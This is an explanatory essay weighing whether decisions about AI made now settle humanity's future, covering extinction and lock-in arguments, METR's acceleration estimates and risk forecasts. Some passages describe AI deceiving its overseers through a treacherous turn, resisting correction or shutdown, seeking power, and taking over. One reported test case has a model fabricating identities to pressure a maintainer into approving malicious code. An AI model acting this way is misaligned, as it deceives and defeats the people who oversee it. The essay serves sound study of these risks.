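# Existential urgency about AI: whether humanity's future depends on decisions made now

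## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Existential urgency is the claim that humanity's long-run future depends on decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) made now, and that acting later would be futile or much less effective. Researchers, company executives, campaigners and politicians make this claim in stronger and weaker forms. Some of them fear that AI could kill everyone or take control of events away from people. Others think whoever controls the most capable systems could permanently decide who rules and by what values. Among people who reject the claim, some think the danger is small, some think it is large but distant, and some doubt that anyone today can tell what would help.

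In early December 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders made a strong political version of the claim when he told the Senate that AI is a "national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced AI, as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). In July of that year, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed a milder version, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" and that society "may need the option to buy time", but they asked the US government only to support work on the tools for slowing down. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

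### Six conditions

These people want different things done, but the claim behind all of their proposals needs the same six conditions to hold.

1. High stakes: the possible outcomes differ enormously in long-run value.
2. Near timing: whatever settles the outcome comes within years or decades.
3. Persistence: nobody can later undo the result.
4. Contingency: the outcome depends on choices.
5. Foreseeability: people alive now can tell which choices help.
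6. A high cost of waiting: the same effort made later would work much less well.

If someone gives each of the six conditions an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. The numbers are only an illustration, and an advocate could reply that a one-in-four chance is plenty when so much is at stake. That reply relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

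Expected value can also favour waiting. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) imagines a person with a 60% chance of making the right decision, where the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. Deciding now has an expected value of 0.6. If somebody later would have an 80% chance of getting it right, leaving the decision to them has an expected value of 0.8, and it would make sense to give up to 0.2 to do so. An advocate of urgency therefore has to show that the stakes are high and also give some reason why the knowledge later people may gain would come too late to use.

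The stakes depend partly on how much the far future counts. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. MacAskill notes that civilisation might persist for billions of years, and on that scale almost any lasting change outweighs everything that happens this century. A person can worry about AI without being a longtermist. Anyone who expects AI to kill the people now alive has reason enough to act, and Sanders spoke of jobs, privacy and children's well-being as well as the future of humanity. But arguments that give AI priority over every other cause usually rely on the importance of the far future.

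An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second case includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, for instance under a tyranny that never ends. A risk can meet this definition even if it is distant, unlikely or impossible to reduce.

People who otherwise disagree most often agree on the condition of contingency, which is that the future is still open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries fixed odds of disaster. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. One of his critics, Dave Karpf, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but concludes that Amodei and other executives should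 not be the ones to choose.

Foreseeability is easier to overlook. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape humanity's whole future but no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment "pivotal" but not "influential", because he measures a time's influentialness by how much expected good a unit of resources does if spent directly then. The hunter-gatherer could not have turned any resources into expected good. If people today are in a similar position with AI, their decisions may matter enormously even though they have no way to tell what they should do.

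### Important and not yet urgent

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in a hundred years and kill everyone unless a spacecraft pushes it aside. The mission would take twenty years to build and fly, and engineers get better at this sort of work every decade. The stakes are enormous, extinction is permanent, the outcome depends on what people do, and everybody knows what would help. But the mission, though vitally important, is not yet urgent, because a government that waited thirty years would lose very little and would probably send a better spacecraft.

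The asteroid becomes an urgent problem if it can only be deflected early. A push changes the asteroid's speed slightly, and the resulting shift in its position grows with time, so a push ten years before impact has to be roughly ten times as strong as one a hundred years before. Suppose engineers will never be able to push hard enough unless they do it at least eighty years before impact. If the mission takes twenty years to build and fly, they have to start today, even though the impact is still a hundred years away.

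The date of a disaster is therefore different from the last date on which a decision could help prevent it, and a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive gives only the first. Amodei holds that pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought the models were informative enough that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, putting off a pause had become much more harmful by 2026 than it was in 2023.

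*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, grants that existential risk from AI is important but denies that it is urgent. It accepts that highly capable AI could threaten humanity and that developers must eventually deal with this, but it ranks other AI harms ahead for now. Its main reason was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, which left "plenty of time". Within about a year, that reason no longer held. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The commentary's form of argument is still sound, but anyone who uses it now needs a different reason for thinking that there is time.

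### Three claims that writers run together

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that the present matters a great deal, that it matters more than any other time, and that somebody must make a particular decision now. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for supporting another.

MacAskill finds strong arguments that this century might be unusually influential, but not strong enough to make it likely that people now live at the most influential time ever. The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is a uniquely important time for how the rest of history goes, but people define it differently. *Hinge of history*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity now have "disproportionate influence over the long-term future". Someone could therefore accept that version and reject MacAskill's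 without changing their view of the present.

The importance of a period does not determine when its decisions must be made. A century could be the most important in history because of something that happens in its ninth decade, with little to decide before then. An urgent decision can also fall in a less important period. If AI systems are about to become too capable to control, the decision about whether to build them must be made now, even if people in the year 2400 will face a choice that matters more. Existential urgency requires only that the present matters a great deal and that some decisions are due now. An argument that the present is probably not the most important time in history therefore leaves much of the claim unrefuted.

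### From Parfit and Sagan to the statements of 2023

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". This was his reason for thinking that the most important part of moral theory concerns future generations. In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan described what might happen on many planets. A species discovers the laws of nature, learns that this knowledge can save or take lives on a huge scale, and soon has the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they do and survive what Sagan called "the time of perils", while others with less luck or foresight die out. Parfit wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". If people act wisely over the next few centuries, he wrote, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and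 its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

MacAskill, who collects these passages, points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. Parfit did offer one argument in a 2015 talk at Oxford. He said that several things, such as a very large asteroid, could end human history soon, and that the danger will be less critical once people have settled other planets.

That argument depends on the danger passing. A "time of perils" now means a limited period of high existential risk, followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. If the risk stayed at, say, 10% a century for ever, humanity would last only about ten more centuries on average, and surviving this one would be worth far less than Parfit supposed. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, thinks the risk will probably fall close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation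 survives. His reasons include cheap detection of dangerous germs, settlements in space, and well-behaved AI that blocks badly behaved AI.

The passages quoted from Parfit and Sagan do not mention AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made AI central to the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the prospect of machines far more capable than people "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". He thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essays on "the most important century" brought the wider idea to more readers.

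By 2023 the period said to be decisive had shrunk from centuries to months. In March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a campaigning nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to flood people with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now." More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

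On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no deadline or policy. Its preamble did refer to "important and urgent risks from AI", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), but someone who did not expect dangerous AI until 2090 could have sincerely signed the sentence itself. Signing the March letter, by contrast, meant taking a position on timing and on the harm of waiting. Amodei signed the May sentence, and his later judgement that a pause in 2023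 made little sense is consistent with it.

### Two ways AI could settle the future

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any system that roughly matches human intelligence. The choice of definition affects forecasts, because a system might match people at most tasks, at great expense, years before it met the stricter definition. Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing it, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

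In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second meaning. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would include an ordinary spam filter. People who call for a ban on superintelligence mean something much narrower.

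AI could determine the long-run future through human extinction or loss of control. A system with goals that nobody intended might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over what happens next. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have described an extreme version. In MacAskill's summary, an AI improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and may surpass all of humanity combined within days or weeks.

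The other route is lock-in, an event that leaves the long-run outcome of some important feature of the world far less open. For example, a ruler or a small group might use AI to keep its values in force indefinitely. This could happen without any accident, even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked, so solving the technical problem of control would not prevent it and might even make it easier.

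MacAskill instead counts an AI takeover as a kind of lock-in, since the AI's goals would then govern the future. He illustrates the time of perils with nuclear weapons and engineered germs. Grouping takeover with extinction has the advantage of separating cases where people lose control of events from cases where some people keep it at the expense of the rest. The six conditions also apply differently to extinction and lock-in. Extinction is permanent by nature, so its persistence needs little argument, but persistence is the main thing an advocate has to establish for lock-in.

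Preventing humanity's destruction could mean permanently fixing part of its future. Shulman expects the time of perils to end partly because advanced technology makes stable policies possible. His example is AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. A world protected in that way would depend for its survival on an arrangement that nobody could later change.

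## The case that decisions made now may settle whether humanity survives

People who fear that AI will kill everyone usually have this chain of events in mind. Companies build a system better than people at research and strategy. They have no reliable way to give it the goals they intend, and it ends up with goals that conflict with human survival. By the time anyone notices, the system is too capable to stop. If they are right, humanity's survival depends on what people decide before such a system exists about how fast to develop AI, how to train it and when to release it.

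Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence*. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a chance of about one in ten that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, higher than his estimate for any other danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone on Earth, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose.

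### How people could lose control

The first problem is that it is hard to say exactly what one wants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers of modern AI face a harder version of the problem because they mostly do not write down a system's goals. They train the system by rewarding some behaviour, and it may learn something they did not intend.

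Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a program that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the reward is fine, but training does not separate the intended goal from a similar one. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same thing on a far larger scale. They point out that natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, but people then invented sweeteners that contain none.

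A system with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if the goal is modest, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay switched on, gather resources, become more capable and stop anyone from changing its goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The AI in this argument resists correction because it will not achieve its goal if people switch it off or alter it, not because it hates anyone.

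Swoboda and colleagues then add the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, which the statistician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion in 1965. The argument does not strictly need this step, because a slow rise in ability would also end with systems that can outwit their supervisors. A fast rise, though, leaves less time to notice that something is wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks an AI system would not need every human skill to kill everyone, and that four kinds would be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. Hacking would let the system move between computers, and persuasion would let it get people to act for it. Irving thinks these skills are very close to what AI companies already train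 for on purpose.

### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Early aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and later aircraft were safer. Ord argues that humanity cannot handle existential risks this way, because nobody could apply the lessons of the first failure.

Tests on weaker AI systems provide only limited evidence that more powerful ones will be safe. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system whose real goals would alarm its developers behaves well while they can switch it off and stops once they cannot. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then be weak evidence of safety, since a trustworthy system and a patient, hostile one would both show it. Even an AI with no such plan could pass every test and go wrong later, because a system that can overpower people has options that no earlier system had. Yudkowsky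 and Soares compare making such an AI safe to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

People who hold this view can still value experiments on today's models, but they argue that a safety method has to work the first time it is needed against a system that could defeat humanity. The pace of development determines how much work researchers can do before then, and every release, including one to a company's own staff, gives a system new chances to act.

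In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He wants a pause now because he does not expect the basic disputes about AI to end before it is too late to change course.

Uncertainty alone would not justify a pause, since people are also unsure what a pause would do. Irving's conclusion also depends on one mistake being much worse than the other. If a pause proves unnecessary, people lose some years of AI's benefits and can then resume, but if they fail to pause when they should have, everyone dies. This is a strong consideration, though it assumes that a pause would not itself make the eventual outcome worse.

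### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on timing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

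Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

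The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

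Anthropic's public account of AI progress was more conservative than METR's, though one might suspect an AI company of exaggerating how fast its products improve. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

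Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger change in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If each supplied half of past progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, the researchers' half must triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

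Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, discoveries increase only with the square root of labour, so two to three times the discoveries would take four to nine times the labour. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so Cotra guesses that they now need a boost of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

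The result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. If labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the range would be roughly three to five instead of four to nine. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The same model also gives a reason for doubt, because if discoveries keep getting harder, AI must give researchers an ever larger boost just to maintain the doubled pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have fair evidence that progress has sped up, but much less evidence about whether it will keep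 speeding up, which matters most for forecasting superintelligence.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

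Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He replies that AI research hardly needs this, because companies mainly want recipes that improve training, and AI can find those by persistently trying many ideas. This is a good reply, but the analogy is weakened by the fact that testing a training recipe can tie up a lot of expensive hardware, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computing power.

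Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the same chance above 50%. They differ mainly over whether better AI could keep producing better AI with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence that this loop would run for long.

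The two forecasts differ less on urgency than their median dates suggest. A median of 2040 still allows a substantial chance of trouble before 2029, and anyone who accepts the rest of the argument would want to prepare for a 20% chance of something irreversible. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause, so accepting a short timeline as a serious possibility does not settle what to do.

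### What a 50% risk means

Irving says he is not claiming precision with his 50%. There are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate, so the number can only express how confident he is. It is still useful because it shows that he does not consider the danger negligible, and other people can ask whether it fits with his other beliefs. But nobody can check whether people who give such estimates are well calibrated, as one can with a weather forecaster, and averaging many estimates does not produce a measurement of the risk.

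Such numbers also refer to different events. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave at least three in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him calling an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, a weaker claim than Irving's that everyone would. He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, whether or not it does so.

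Another problem with surveys of AI researchers is that the answers can depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The survey shows that serious concern was common in the field, but its exact percentages deserve little weight, and the answers date from well before the advances of 2026.

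An estimate is more informative when its author shows how they reached it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, multiplying his probabilities for six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
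| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone impressed by the progress of 2026 might raise the table's first figure from 65% to 95%, but that would lift the total only to about 7.5%. Someone who doubts that AI would seek power, and lowers the figure for that from 65% to 10%, would get a total below 1%. On these numbers, the total depends more on whether AI would seek power than on when AI arrives.

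### Would AI seek that much power?

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad directly disputes this part of the argument. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that it does not follow that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way.

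Advocates often answer that the AI will be misaligned, meaning that it will have goals people do not want it to have. Thorstad objects that misalignment alone does not make an AI dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not threaten anyone. The argument works only if the AI cares so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it would accept a global catastrophe. He thinks the tomato and key examples, which involve very simple programs, fall far short of showing that an AI would have such goals.

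Thorstad adds that language models understand morality much better than those programs did. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt to prove that AI would seek power. In a simple example, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goals are equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is best in three cases out of four. The full theorem is far more general, but the idea is that most possible goals favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind fall short of what the argument needs,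 because keeping options open is far from ruling the world and developers do not pick an AI's goals at random.

Bostrom had already replied to the point about moral understanding. He argued that an AI could know perfectly well what its makers meant and still pursue the goal that training gave it. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what the model knows and how it behaves in conversation. It is weaker evidence of what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own for days or weeks, and a deceptive system would give the same answer.

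Recent behaviour by AI agents gives that reply some support. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos 5 model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which has found no evidence of real-world harm. The model would presumably condemn such behaviour if asked, yet it engaged in it while working on a task. But this was nothing like an attempt to take over the world, so it does not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence at that scale.

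However, Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, which is more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Carlsmith's premise is only that some unsafe systems would. If companies run millions of AI agents, a rare fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe, unless the well-behaved agents can contain the others. Thorstad has shown that the usual arguments do not establish that catastrophic power-seeking is likely by default, which is a serious problem for anyone as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. But someone who thinks the chance is 10% can accept most of his paper, because it does not show that such power-seeking is unlikely.

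### What this means for urgency

If the argument is right, the stakes are clearly high, and extinction would clearly be permanent. A takeover that leaves people alive would be permanent only if they could never regain control, which the argument assumes because the AI would be more capable. The evidence for a near date is real but incomplete. METR's measurements make a date within a few years believable, and even Erdil gives it a high enough probability that a prudent government would plan for it.

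Companies paused some training in 2026, so the pace of AI development is at least partly a choice. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, careful training and cautious release would hardly help, and the only choice that matters is whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. No single company or country can make that choice for the rest. Irving's 50% leaves more room for decisions to improve the odds, but it doesn't show which decisions would.

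The argument mostly assumes that people can tell in advance which decisions would help. It explains why trial and error could fail but doesn't identify a method that would work. In his interview, Christiano says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A pause requires less knowledge, because people can see that a system is too dangerous to build before they know how to make it safe. They would still need to know when to stop and what to do with the time. How much such measures could reduce the risk has to be calculated separately.

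The best reason to think that waiting is dangerous is that there is no second attempt, which sets a deadline that better knowledge cannot extend. But people may not have to do all of the work themselves before that deadline. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control their successors during the intelligence explosion. If they do, much of today's technical research may matter little, and the urgent task would be to make sure that people can still slow down or stop when those systems arrive.

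## The case that decisions made now may fix values and power for the far future

Humanity could survive advanced AI and still lose most of its say over the future. If a government used obedient AI to overpower every rival and keep its own principles in force forever, people would have to live under those principles no matter what they later learned.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove the causes that have brought institutions down until now. It is the fullest reply to the obvious objection that nothing lasts into the far future, an objection supported by cases like Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years.

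By their definition, a feature of the world is locked in if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before some moment and far fewer outcomes have any real chance after it. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so people do not lock in the future merely by learning more about it. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

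Ord defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it does not specify who must be unable to change it. A dictator who could free everyone tomorrow, but certainly never will, has fixed the future as firmly as one who has made release impossible. They admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash ruler's decree from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

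### How an institution could last for millions of years

The paper makes three assertions, all on the assumption that AGI exists.

1. People could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that competently and faithfully pursue those values.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

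Preserving values has always been hard because writing records so little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. A future institution could store and consult an entire mind, such as a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

Computers can keep such a record exact by storing several copies and using the version that most copies agree on. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five, about once in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially with the number of copies if the errors are independent. An earthquake could ruin every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies on different continents. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then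 destroy them all.

Faithful pursuit is harder, because an AI has to keep learning in order to act in a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AI systems to a state the institution has already tested. For an important decision, the institution could start up the original mind, which has learned nothing since the founding, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the way the institution presents the facts might sway that mind, it could start many copies, brief them in different ways, and let them argue and vote.

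A majority vote among copies of an AI system removes random drift in their values, but it does not help if the same argument changes every copy's mind. Less-informed copies would therefore also question the better-informed ones and look for departures from the original values. If some line of thought repeatedly led loyal systems to doubt those values, the institution could keep its systems away from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all progress.

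All this assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. According to the paper, lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of that problem, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years inspecting each system before using it.

To last, the institution would also have to withstand disasters and enemies. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 a century. If that risk never fell, a civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the argument depends on an AI civilisation being tougher than ours. There is good reason to think it would be, since germs would not affect it and it could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked out the sun.

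Coups often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI guards would do neither. The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. When the authors wrote, renting computing hardware roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall much further. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, raise a rival power or escape to unclaimed parts of space.

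Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about preserving values and resisting disruption as solid, and are less sure about faithful pursuit. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could forbid change. *Against Coercion* (2026) challenges the weakest argument, faithful pursuit, on the grounds that an AI able to reason would treat an imposed constitution as an external constraint, pretend to share its values, and look for ways around it.

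If that is right, a ruler could not count on AI guards for a million years, or perhaps even for one year. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that if people never learn to control AI and keep building it anyway, the likely result is rule by AI, and humans still would not decide the future.

### Why history might settle down

MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI. The essay disputes both parts of a view held by some longtermists, that extinction lasts but the effects of everything else fade over enough time. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If no other species on Earth did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, this part of the universe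 would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and its long-run value would depend partly on whether humans do better than their replacements.

An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation too, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the far future is comparing civilisations. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but refuse to ask whether the far future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

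He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change its expected value. He calls this persistent path-dependence. Almost nothing in history seems to qualify, but he notes that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. He describes four ways in which technology could give people more control over the future:

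- **AGI-enforced institutions.** A dominant power could have an AI enforce a constitution and consult the original version whenever a dispute arose. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could check that the other's military AI obeyed it.
- **Immortality.** Rulers could stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.
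- **The design of new beings.** Most future minds will probably be AI, and their makers will choose what they want. A dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to approve of the regime.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot might make it impossible for any evidence to shake their faith. If such a person holds power for centuries, the belief does too.

Some of these mechanisms are stronger than others. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators fall for other reasons. Copies of Stalin are more worrying than an ageless Stalin, because they would also remove the disloyal officials.

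Other developments would also reduce the upheavals that have ruined earlier plans. One is technological maturity, when all the major discoveries have been made and no new invention can upset the existing order. Another is a concentration of power that leaves no outside rivals. MacAskill thinks this would probably go especially badly under a dictator, because the likely winners of a contest for such power are more likely than other people to be sadists or psychopaths, and nobody could make them listen to criticism.

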